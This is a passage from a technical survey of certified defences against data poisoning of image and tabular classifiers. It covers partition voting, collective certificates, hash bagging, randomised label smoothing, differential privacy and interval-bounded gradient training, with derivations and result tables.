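With 50 parts, DPA had a certified accuracy of 46.4% on CIFAR-10 against 10 insertions or deletions, so no attack of that size can push its test error above 53.6%, compared with about 30% on clean data. The bound is exact for the clustering defence of Levine and Feizi on MNIST-1-7. That defence certified every correct prediction, so no attack within its budget of label flips can raise its error above the clean 4.5%.

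Usually, though, the bound is loose. Let $w_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ makes the defence wrong on test input $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $m$ test inputs,

$$\max_a\frac1m\sum_i w_i(a)\ \le\ \frac1m\sum_i\max_a w_i(a)\ \le\ 1-\text{certified accuracy}.$$

The left-hand side is the true worst case, in which the attacker picks one poisoned set for the whole test set. The middle expression lets the attacker pick a new poisoned set for each input. The last step loosens the bound further because a certificate can fail to cover an input that is safe.

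### Three inputs and one poisoned example

Suppose a defence classifies three test inputs correctly, and each changes only if the attacker corrupts one particular part of the training data.

| Part corrupted | Input A | Input B | Input C | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | wrong | right | right | 1 |
| Part 2 | right | wrong | right | 1 |
| Part 3 | right | right | wrong | 1 |

If the attacker can corrupt one part, each input can be misclassified under some attack, so none gets a pointwise certificate. The converted bound is therefore three errors out of three, although no single attack can cause more than one.

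In a majority vote the difference is often smaller, because an attacker can overturn a narrow result by corrupting any model that voted for the winner. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) give an example in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* with three models and three inputs, where each input gets two correct votes and a different model is wrong each time. Corrupting any one model can overturn two of the three results. Pointwise certificates again cover none of the inputs, although one prediction always stays correct.

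For a budget of one poisoned example, a defender can find the worst case by trying every part in turn, as Wang and colleagues did for DPA and Finite Aggregation. They call the pointwise figure "certified fraction" and the joint figure "certified accuracy". For DPA with 50 parts on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 70.15%, the pointwise figure was 67.85% and the joint figure was 68.79%. The joint figure shows that one poisoned example can lower accuracy by at most 1.36 percentage points, compared with the 2.30 implied by the pointwise figure. On MNIST the two figures were equal, because corrupting a single part could change all four of the correct predictions that lacked a certificate.

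Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 parts out of 50.

### Certifying the whole test set at once

Chen and colleagues replace this enumeration with an optimisation problem. Let $A_g$ be 1 if the attacker corrupts model $g$ and 0 if not. When each example belongs to only one part, the attacker chooses these values subject to $\sum_g A_g\le r$ and tries to overturn as many predictions as possible. Let $V_j(c)$ be the number of models that vote for class $c$ on input $x_j$, let $f_g(x_j)$ be the vote of model $g$, and let $c_j$ be the winner. The attacker overturns the prediction if some rival $c$ satisfies

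$$V_j(c_j)-\sum_g A_g\,\mathbb{1}[f_g(x_j)=c_j]\ <\ V_j(c)+\sum_g A_g\,\mathbb{1}[f_g(x_j)\ne c]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[c<c_j].$$

The winner loses the votes of any corrupted models that supported it, and the rival gains the votes of any that did not already support the rival. The last term settles ties. To bound the error, the defender counts only inputs that the vote classifies correctly without an attack. A collective certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of predictions survive the same attack.

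This is an integer programme, and Chen and colleagues class it as NP-hard. They make it manageable in three ways:

- They drop every input that already has a pointwise certificate, since no attack within the budget can change it.
- They split the remaining inputs into groups and solve each group separately. The attacker may use a different poisoned set for each group, so the sum of the results can only overstate the damage. Groups of one input give back the pointwise bound, and a single group containing all the inputs gives the exact answer.
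- They stop the solver after an average of two seconds per input and use its upper bound on the damage, which is valid even if the solver has not finished.

Larger groups give tighter bounds if the solver has enough time, but can give looser ones under a time limit. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the best group size tested rose from 75 images at 5 changes to 200 at 20 changes.

The table compares the two methods on the same trained models. Bank contains records from a telemarketing campaign, Electricity concerns rises and falls in electricity prices, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The last column shows how much the collective certificate reduces the number of correct predictions that an attacker might make wrong.

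| Dataset | Models | Changes | Pointwise certified accuracy | Collective certified accuracy | Reduction in possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20 | 2 | 76.2% | 76.6% | 36% |
| Electricity | 20 | 5 | 73.6% | 74.6% | 26% |
| Bank | 20 | 1 | 77.9% | 78.3% | 19% |
| Bank | 20 | 5 | 38.2% | 38.8% | 2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 5 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 58.6% | 61.5% | 25% |
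| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 47.1% | 51.1% | 18% |

On CIFAR-10 at 10 changes, the bound on the error falls from 52.9% to 48.9%. This is a useful gain, but most of the gap to the clean error of 30% remains. The gain usually shrinks as the budget grows. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget allows far more attacks, so one of them is likely to make most of the vulnerable predictions wrong at once. They solved the Bank and Electricity problems exactly, within about 100 seconds. On Bank at 5 changes, the pointwise count was within 2% of the exact answer, assuming the attacker controls every vote of a corrupted model.

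### Hash bagging

Ordinary bagging draws its subsamples at random, so some training examples end up in many of them. With 50 subsamples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, an image is in one subsample on average, but roughly two dozen of the 50,000 images are in six or more. An attacker who knows the subsamples can target those images. Once the attacker's examples are in the training data of more than half of the models, no certificate based on the votes alone can guarantee any prediction. In this setting, bagging had a collective certified accuracy of zero at a budget of 5.

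That limit applies to a fixed list of subsamples. Jia and colleagues' certificate instead covers the vote over all possible subsamples. In the same experiments, it still certified 65.6% of Fashion-MNIST's test images at a budget of 5, with a small probability of error.

Hash bagging chooses the subsamples with hash functions. The defender uses one hash function to divide the $N$ training examples into $\lfloor N/K\rfloor$ parts of about $K$ examples each and trains a model on each part. To train more models, the defender divides the same data again with another hash function. An inserted or deleted example affects at most one model per hash function. With one hash function, the method is the same as DPA.

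DPA ties the number of models to the amount of data each one is trained on. With 50,000 images and 1,000 per model, there must be 50 models. Hash bagging removes this restriction. A defender could use three hash functions to train 120 models on 1,000 images each, and one insertion would affect at most three models.

However, the extra models do not make the guarantee stronger. When Chen and colleagues fixed the subsample size at 1% of Fashion-MNIST and varied the number of models, the collective guarantee improved until the subsamples' combined size equalled that of the training set, as in DPA, and then declined slightly. Hash bagging's advantage over ordinary bagging is much larger. On CIFAR-10, hash bagging achieved 61.5% at the budget where ordinary bagging achieved zero, and the two methods had about the same accuracy without an attack.

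### Do per-input limits exaggerate indiscriminate attacks?

When they proposed the lethal dose conjecture, Wang and colleagues remarked that limits for single inputs are easy to convert into limits for a whole distribution, for example by averaging them, while the reverse is difficult. Suya and colleagues object that this conversion exaggerates the power of an indiscriminate attacker, because it treats each test input as if it had its own poisoned training set. If two inputs require entirely different poison, an attacker may be unable to fit both within the poisoning limit. The conjecture also covers attackers who delete or modify training examples, who may be much stronger than attackers who can only add them.

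Suya and colleagues illustrate the gap by comparing certificates with known attacks. On CIFAR-10, DPA with 500 parts has a certified accuracy of 0% at 0.5% poison, but the best indiscriminate attack they cite uses 3% poison and lowers a single network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. On MNIST, Finite Aggregation has a certified accuracy of 0% at 1% poison, while 3% poison lowers a single network's accuracy from over 99% to about 90%. Suya and colleagues think an undiscovered attack is unlikely to close this gap, but they present this as speculation.

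The zeros in these two comparisons come from a separate assumption, that one poisoned example is enough to control a whole model, which Suya and colleagues also criticise. The budgets are 250 examples against 500 parts and 600 examples against 1,200 parts, enough to reach half of the models. A collective certificate would also fall to zero at about this point, so the comparisons don't show what the attacker loses by having to choose a single poisoned set.

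Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues drop this assumption for label flips in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026). For each model and each class, they calculate how many labels an attacker must flip to make the model vote for that class. They then find the fewest label flips that change enough votes to overturn the result. Suppose "cat" beats "dog" by six votes to four and wins ties. The attacker must switch two votes, so the standard certificate covers only one flip. If every model that voted for "cat" needs 21 flips to switch, the attacker needs 42, and the certificate covers 41.

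With one type of model on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images were certified against at least 219 label flips when there were 10 parts, but only 173 when there were 1,000. On MNIST, the figure was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Much of the apparent need for many parts therefore came from the way earlier certificates treated each model. The calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks, which ordinary networks only approximate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certify each test input separately, so the attacker can still flip different labels for each one.

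An earlier method, LabelCert, removes both sources of slack on small problems. It computes the exact number of predictions that one set of label flips can change, again for infinitely wide networks (*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, 2024). Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it on two classes from the Cora-ML citation graph, with 20 labelled nodes. When an attacker could flip four labels, the exact pointwise certificate guaranteed no predictions for any of the graph networks. For the networks they compared directly, the collective certificate guaranteed that over 40% of the predictions on a sample of 50 nodes would not change.

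Both certificates are exact, so apart from any effect of using different samples of nodes, this difference arises because the attacker must choose one set of flips for all nodes. The difference is far larger than the gains on voting defences, probably because flips that push predictions towards one class do not threaten nodes already assigned to that class. Chen and colleagues rule out this conflict by assuming that a corrupted model can vote against the winner on every input. LabelCert's running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred training points.

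### Stable predictions can be wrong

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines a certificate as a lower bound on how much of the training set an attacker must change to flip a prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. A program that always answers "cat" therefore has a perfect certificate for every input, but it is wrong 90% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes.

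A bound on total error therefore has to count only certified predictions that match the true labels. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with 50 models and 10 changes, at least 5,912 of the 10,000 predictions stay the same under any attack, but the guarantee covers only 5,113 correct ones. For a new input without a label, a voting certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Guaranteeing that it is also correct requires further assumptions about how labels relate to inputs.

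### From a test set to the distribution

So far, these bounds concern the errors on one particular test set. A different sample from the same distribution would give a somewhat different certified accuracy. If the $m$ test inputs are independent draws that played no part in building the defence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a margin. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified accuracy over the whole distribution is at least the measured value minus

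$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and $\delta=0.01$, the margin is $\sqrt{4.605/20{,}000}\approx0.015$, or 1.5 percentage points. DPA's bound of 53.6% on the test error becomes a bound of 55.1% on the error over the distribution, with 99% confidence. The margin would be 6.2 points for Dogfish's 600 test images and 21 points for the graph experiment's 50 test inputs.

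The same 1.5-point margin extends a collective certificate from the test set to the whole distribution, even if the attacker chooses the poison after seeing the test set. The attack that causes the highest error over the whole distribution does not depend on the test inputs, so with 99% confidence its true error is at most 1.5 points above its error on the test set. The collective bound covers every attack, including this one, so adding 1.5 points to it bounds the true error. For the vote of 50 models at 10 changes, the bound rises from 48.9% to 50.4%.

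A defender who tries several settings on the test set and reports the best one needs a wider margin. With 20 settings, it is enough to divide $\delta$ by 20, which widens the margin for 10,000 images from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

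## What do random label flips and differential privacy guarantee?

Voting defences such as DPA limit how many models each training example can affect. A defender can instead put so much randomness into training that a few changed examples barely alter the probability of any outcome. Suppose 95% of random training runs would produce a model that labels a certain email as spam. If one changed example can shift that probability only slightly, the attacker needs many changes to push it below half and flip the majority answer. Bagging gets its randomness from training on random subsamples. Other methods add noise to the labels, the inputs or the learning algorithm.

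### Flipping labels at random

Randomised smoothing adds noise to data many times and takes the majority answer. Researchers first used it against attackers who alter test inputs. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applied it to training labels and obtained the first pointwise certificate against poisoning. The certificate assumes an attacker who can flip labels but cannot change the inputs.

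Suppose each training label, 0 or 1, is flipped independently with probability $q$, and a classifier trained on the result classifies one test input. The defence predicts the class that this classifier is most likely to output over the random flips. Let $p$ be the probability of that class.

If an attacker has already flipped $r$ labels, the random flips partly hide the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, comes to

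$$r\,(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

between the noisy clean labels and the noisy attacked ones. It shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches one half, where the labels become pure noise. To overturn the prediction, the attacker must lower $p$ to one half, which takes a divergence of at least $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$. Training cannot increase the divergence, because the labels are all it has to work from. The prediction is therefore safe whenever

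$$r\ \le\ \frac{\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

With $p=0.99$, this certifies 4 flips at $q=0.3$, 80 at $q=0.45$ and 322 at $q=0.475$. But more noise makes the models worse and lowers $p$. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tight version of the bound, which takes longer to compute and certifies about twice as many flips.

### Replacing the vote with a formula

A defender could estimate $p$ by training many models on randomly flipped labels, but this would give very weak certificates. Even if 1,000 models all agreed, the defender could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which certifies 5 flips at $q=0.3$. Certifying 1,000 flips with the same formula requires the losing class to have a probability below about $10^{-295}$, which no feasible number of samples could establish.

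Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by fitting a linear classifier by least squares. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i\alpha_i y_i$, and it predicts class 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the inputs, so the defender computes them once. The random flips turn the score into a sum of independent random terms.

Chernoff's inequality bounds the chance that such a sum falls far below its average. For any $t>0$, the quantity $e^{t(1/2-\sum_i\alpha_iy_i)}$ is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the score is one half or less. Its average is therefore at least the probability of a low score, and independence turns the average into a product:

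$$P\Big(\sum_i\alpha_iy_i\le\tfrac12\Big)\ \le\ \min_{t>0}\ e^{t/2}\prod_i\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\alpha_iy_i}\big].$$

The factor is $q+(1-q)e^{-t\alpha_i}$ for a label that was 1 before the random flips and $(1-q)+qe^{-t\alpha_i}$ for a label that was 0. Finding the best $t$ is an easy one-variable problem and gives a lower bound on $p$ to put into the formula for $r$. The certificate has no failure probability, because the calculation uses no random samples.

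Suppose a prediction depends on 100 labels, all equal to 1 and each with weight 0.01. At $q=0.3$ the score averages 0.7, and the inequality limits the chance of a score of one half or less to 0.00016. The simple formula then certifies 10 flips and the tight version 19, although an attacker would have to flip about half of the labels. Both certificates are lower because they use only $p$, and so have to hold for every training procedure with the same $p$. Mohgaonkar and colleagues make this criticism of both smoothing and ordinary partition votes.

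### Results for label flips

The table gives certified accuracy for one noise level per dataset, and for two on MNIST-1-7.

| Dataset | $q$ | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips | 100 flips as share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.3 | 94.0% | 93.2% | 89.2% | 0.8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.45 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 75.4% | 0.8% |
| Dogfish | 0.0001 | 89.5% | 86.7% | 51.7% | 5.6% |
| IMDB | 0.1 | 75.9% | 70.3% | 47.9% | 0.4% |
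| CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 71.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.025 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 50.5% | 0.2% |

On MNIST-1-7, the heavier noise lowers certified accuracy by about 15 points at small budgets but raises it at large ones. At 1,000 flips, it is 65.6% with $q=0.45$ and 57.3% with $q=0.3$. A fairly crude attack with 1,000 flips reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 15.0%. On Dogfish, 23 flips were enough to change an undefended network's answer on more than 99% of the test images, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at the same budget. In both comparisons, the attacker may choose different flips for each test image.

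The certified accuracy on IMDB at 100 flips is below the 50% that a program would get by always answering "positive". Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the harder datasets needed much less noise, because a few random flips reduced the models trained on them almost to guessing.

They also attacked their own defence on MNIST-1-7, and its accuracy under attack was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy. So the certificates were fairly close to the true worst-case accuracy there, despite the slack in the 100-label example.

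The method requires features that the attacker's labels have not influenced. For MNIST-1-7, the features came from a network trained on the other eight digits, and for CIFAR-10, from a network trained without labels. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised voting defence, which more than doubled the CIFAR-10 result, has the same requirement. Mohgaonkar and colleagues combine the two ideas by using smoothed linear classifiers as the members of a partition vote. They can then use each member's certificate instead of assuming that one flipped label controls its vote.

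### Adding noise to the inputs

To guard against triggers on training images, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise to every feature of every training input, train many models on different noisy copies and let them vote. Let $\delta_i$ be the change that the attacker makes to input $i$, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ the vote shares of the top two classes. The prediction is the same as without the triggers in the training data if

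$$\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2}\ <\ \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Gaussian function $\Phi$ from earlier. If the attacker puts one trigger on $r$ inputs, the longest trigger that the certificate covers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt r$.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and vote shares of 99% and 1%, the right-hand side is 1.16. A trigger that turns a single pixel from black to white has length 1, so the guarantee covers one such image but not two. If the attacker adds a trigger to 100 images, its length in each can be at most 0.116. The guarantee also does not cover changes to labels, because it compares the poisoned model with one trained on clean inputs and the attacker's labels.

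Weber and colleagues tested triggers of length 0.1. They trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning pre-trained networks on only 0.1% of the training data. Accuracy on clean images barely changed on MNIST and fell by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Among triggered images that had fooled an ordinary network, the vote certified correct answers for 23% to 25%. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it did so for 9% to 16% with 200 models. With one existing filter, which has no guarantee, 57% to 64% of the triggered MNIST images were classified correctly, compared with about 40% with the vote.

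For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Weber and colleagues compute the vote exactly, without training any models. This worked well on a table of email features, where they certified 33% to 42% of the successful triggers, but hardly at all on images.

However, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that this kind of additive noise is feasible in theory but has limited effectiveness against backdoors. In *BagFlip* (2022), Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni combined bagging with random flips of features and labels. They report that, on images and malware, its guarantees are at least as strong as those of earlier methods against ordinary poisoning, and stronger against backdoors.

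Adding noise to individual entries gives weak guarantees against attacks that replace whole examples. An image with 784 pixels and a label has 785 entries, so a certificate for 1,000 changed entries covers only one completely replaced image.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to protect people whose records appear in a dataset. It ensures that a published result hardly depends on any one record. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that the same property limits poisoning. This limit applies whether the attacker changes, adds or deletes examples, and whatever those examples contain.

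A randomised learner $M$ is differentially private with parameter $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}$ if, for every two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and for every set $S$ of models,

$$P\big(M(D')\in S\big)\ \le\ e^{\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}}\,P\big(M(D)\in S\big).$$

The privacy parameter $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}$ is unrelated to the poison fraction $\epsilon$, although papers usually write both as $\epsilon$. A poison fraction of $\epsilon=0.1$ allows one poisoned point for every ten clean ones. If $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=0.1$, changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105.

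The bound on the loss follows in two steps. For a loss that is never negative, the expected loss equals the area under the curve of $P(\text{loss}>a)$ as $a$ runs from zero upwards. The models with a loss above $a$ form one of the sets $S$ in the definition, so changing one example raises the curve at every point by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}}$, and the area by no more than that. An attacker who changes $k$ examples can do so one at a time, and each change contributes another factor. This gives the group-privacy bound

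$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss after } k \text{ changes}]\ \le\ e^{k\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{clean loss}].$$

If the expected clean loss is 0.05 and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=0.1$, 10 changes can raise it to at most $0.05\times e^{1}=0.136$. For 50 changes the bound is $0.05\times e^{5}=7.4$, which is too large to be useful. The table applies the same calculation to an expected clean error of 5% and has a dash where the bound exceeds 100%.

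| Changed examples | $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=0.01$ | $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=0.1$ | $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 13.6% | – |
| 50 | 8.2% | – | – |
| 390 | – | – | – |

The last row is the 3% budget for MNIST-1-7. To keep the error below 13.6% there, the learner would need $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}$ of about 0.0026.

The bound applies to any private learner and needs neither a convex loss nor assumptions about the data. It directly limits the average error over the whole test distribution, with no conversion from single predictions. However, it also averages over the learner's randomness, so a particular trained model may do worse. The definition of differential privacy limits that risk too. If clean training produces a model with more than 20% error once in a thousand runs, then after 10 changes to the training data at $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=0.1$,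 this happens at most 2.7 times in a thousand.

Many practical learners satisfy only approximate privacy, which adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the definition. With probability up to $\delta$, one changed example may then have any effect at all, so the loss needs an upper limit $B$ for the argument to work. Each change multiplies the expected loss by at most $e^{\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}}$ and adds at most $B\delta$. After $k$ changes the bound is

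$$e^{k\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{clean loss}]\ +\ B\delta\,\frac{e^{k\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}}-1}{e^{\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}}-1}.$$

For the error rate, $B=1$. In the example with 10 changes, $\delta=10^{-5}$ leaves the bound at 13.6%, while $\delta=0.01$ raises it to 29.9%.

### How much damage attacks do to private learners

Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner. One adds a random term to the training objective, and the other trains normally and then adds noise to the parameters. The attacker knows the data and the noise distribution but not the noise the learner will draw. The attacker chooses which examples to alter and then adjusts them step by step.

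On an artificial dataset of 317 points with $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=0.1$, altering 10 points had little effect. The expected logistic loss on the attacker's evaluation points was 0.60, compared with 1.79 when the attacker could alter every point. On medical records of 310 patients, the attacker altered up to 100 records and pushed the learner towards classifying ten patients with spinal abnormalities as normal. On a dataset of 1,598 red wines with $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=1$, altering 100 entries substantially raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines.

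The attacks always did less damage than the bound allows. This is expected at large budgets, since altering 100 points at $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=0.1$ allows the loss to grow by a factor of 22,000. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose because it does not account for how the learner works, or that their attacks may be too weak. When they weakened the privacy guarantee by raising $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}$ from 0.1 to 0.5, with 100 altered points, the attacks became more effective and came closer to the bound.

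### The price in accuracy

The noise that provides privacy also makes the model less accurate. The cost is easiest to calculate for a learner that adds noise to its finished parameters. Suppose every input has length at most 1, and the learner minimises the average hinge loss plus $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|_2^2$. Replacing one of $n$ examples then moves the trained parameters by at most $2/(\lambda n)$. To hide a shift of that size in $d$ dimensions, the standard method adds noise with an average length of

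$$\frac{2d}{\lambda n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}}.$$

For MNIST-1-7, with $d=784$, $n=13{,}007$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=0.1$, the noise has an average length of about 120. It typically changes the score of an image of length 1 by about 4, compared with a target margin of only 1 in training. Such a model would be close to guessing, and its certificate would cover only a handful of changes. Ten times as much data or regularisation would reduce the noise tenfold, but strong regularisation prevents the model from fitting the clean data closely. Private learning therefore works best with many examples and few features.

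### Certificates from private training of neural networks

Recent work gets stronger guarantees from differential privacy by certifying individual predictions. In a two-class problem, suppose 5% of random training runs give the losing answer. With $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}=0.1$, changing $k$ training examples can raise this share to at most $5\%\times e^{0.1k}$, which stays below half for up to 23 changes.

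*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) sharpens this argument by replacing the single pair of $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}$ and $\delta$ with a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every value of $\epsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}$. The paper mainly applies this to DP-SGD, a private way to train neural networks. At each step, DP-SGD picks a small random batch of examples, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients.

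Several poisoned examples can be in the same batch, so their combined effect on one step grows with their number. According to the 2026 paper, an earlier privacy-based analysis by Liu and colleagues overlooked this. The new analysis accounts for it by separately treating every split of the budget into additions and deletions. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it gave higher certified accuracy than the earlier approach.

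In the paper's approximation, one DP-SGD step at the noise levels in these experiments behaves almost like adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the chance that the step uses a given example. The MNIST networks trained for eight passes over the data with $\sigma=3$ and batches of about 128 images. Under this approximation, if 99% of training runs agree on a prediction, these settings certify it against roughly 53 added or deleted images, or 0.09% of the training set. Sixteen passes would reduce this to about 37, because poisoned images can affect every extra step.

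Privacy profiles also make it possible to combine noise in training with noise on the test input. The combined certificate works for both DP-SGD and DPA. It also covers the effect of a trigger on the test input, up to a stated trigger length.

Certifying DP-SGD requires estimating the vote shares by training many networks, so there is a small probability that a certificate is false. The experiments started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and the guarantee holds only if that network is clean.

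## Can the training run itself be bounded?

Voting, smoothing and private training get their guarantees by changing how the defender trains. Another approach leaves ordinary training almost unchanged, but follows the run step by step to compute a region containing every model that an attacker within the budget could make it produce. If even the worst model in this region does well on a test set, no such attack can make the trained model do badly on it.

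Let $\Theta$ be the region, and let $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$, $M$ and $J$ again stand for the datasets the attacker can create, the training procedure and the quantity the attacker wants to maximise. Then

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})}J\big(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big)\ \le\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}J(\theta).$$

The right-hand side no longer involves the training data, so the defender can bound it with methods for checking trained networks. The defender can also use the same region to bound the total test error, to certify a single prediction, or to cover a backdoor attack if the test input may vary as well.

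### One training step

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss for each example in a batch and averages the gradients. It then multiplies the average by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which carries an interval for each parameter through every step.

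Suppose a model has one parameter, equal to 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The batch contains ten examples, each with a gradient of 0.4. Without an attack, the new parameter is $1-0.1\times0.4=0.96$. Now suppose an attacker can replace one example with another whose gradient is anything from −1 to 1.

- The nine remaining gradients add up to 3.6, so the total lies between 2.6 and 4.6.
- The average lies between 0.26 and 0.46.
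- The new parameter lies between $1-0.046=0.954$ and $1-0.026=0.974$.

An arbitrary example could have a far larger gradient, so the defender has to enforce the limits of −1 and 1 by clipping. Clipping replaces any entry of an example's gradient above a chosen limit $\kappa$ with $\kappa$, and any entry below $-\kappa$ with $-\kappa$. This is the only change AGT makes to training, and it is not needed against attackers who can alter examples only by a limited amount.

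In a batch of $b$ examples, the attacker can raise the average most by replacing the $n$ examples with the smallest gradients. If $\delta_i^U$ is an upper limit on the clipped gradient of example $i$, the average is at most

$$\frac1b\Big(n\kappa+\text{the sum of the } b-n \text{ largest } \delta_i^U\Big).$$

The lower limit follows in the same way. For a neural network, AGT finds the limits on each gradient by passing intervals forwards through the layers, then backwards through the gradient calculation.

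### Why the intervals widen

From the second step on, even the clean gradients are uncertain, because they depend on a parameter that the attacker may already have moved. In the example, suppose each clean data point has loss $\tfrac12(\theta-0.6)^2$. Its gradient is $\theta-0.6$, which is 0.4 at $\theta=1$ and between 0.354 and 0.374 after the first step.

Interval arithmetic calculates the new lower limit from the lowest parameter, 0.954, and the largest possible average gradient, 0.4366. These two values cannot occur together, because an average gradient that large requires a clean gradient of 0.374, which occurs only when the parameter is at its highest. The table compares the intervals with the true range when the attacker controls one example in ten at every step.

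| Steps | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.954 to 0.974 | 0.954 to 0.974 |
| 2 | 0.910 to 0.952 | 0.912 to 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.604 to 0.908 | 0.688 to 0.824 |
| 20 | 0.149 to 1.172 | 0.566 to 0.755 |

In reality, the nine clean examples keep pulling the parameter back towards 0.6, and in the long run the attacker can hold it only between about 0.49 and 0.71. Interval arithmetic turns this stabilising pull into extra uncertainty, because at each step it adds the width of the gradient interval to that of the parameter interval. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) point out in *MIBP-Cert* that the intervals can therefore never shrink, even after training has reached an optimum.

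The bound is also looser for models with many parameters, because AGT picks the worst $n$ examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose the same $n$ examples for all of them. AGT also treats every batch separately, as if the attacker could poison $n$ examples in each. Unless something limits how the poisoned examples are spread across batches, the certificate still covers only $n$ of them in the whole dataset, since they could all land in the same batch.

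If the attacker replaces one example in a batch of 10,000 instead of one in a batch of ten, the interval after the first step is a thousand times narrower. AGT therefore works best with large batches and few steps, but ordinary training often uses small batches and many steps.

### What the intervals certify on real data

Sosnin and Müller's group tested AGT on four tasks. The running times are for one training step.

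| Task | Training examples | Batch size | Passes over the data | Time with AGT | Ordinary time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 s | 0.12 s |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3 | 1.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 6,000 | 2 | 0.96 s | 0.10 s |
| Steering a car | 31,573 | 10,000 | 2 | 53 s | 42 s |

Sosnin and colleagues say that bounding the training run typically takes less than twice as much computation as ordinary training, but for the retinal scans it took almost ten times as much.

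Against an attacker who can only change labels on MNIST, AGT certified more than random label flips did when just a few labels could be changed, but it never beat voting. AGT computed its bounds in a few seconds, while training the 3,000 models for the vote takes about 20 hours. However, each batch contained the entire dataset, so the MNIST run consisted of only three parameter updates, and the comparison gives little evidence of how AGT would do in a longer run.

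The retinal scan experiment is closer to practical use. The researchers first trained a network on three of the four scan classes, then adjusted only its last layer with scans of the fourth, a rare abnormality called drusen. They assumed that the attacker could poison only these new scans, which made up half of each batch of 6,000. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy, so the extra training was guaranteed to help, until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans.

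The network was much more vulnerable to triggers. Even with clean training data, certified accuracy fell below 50% when each pixel of a test image could change by up to 0.009.

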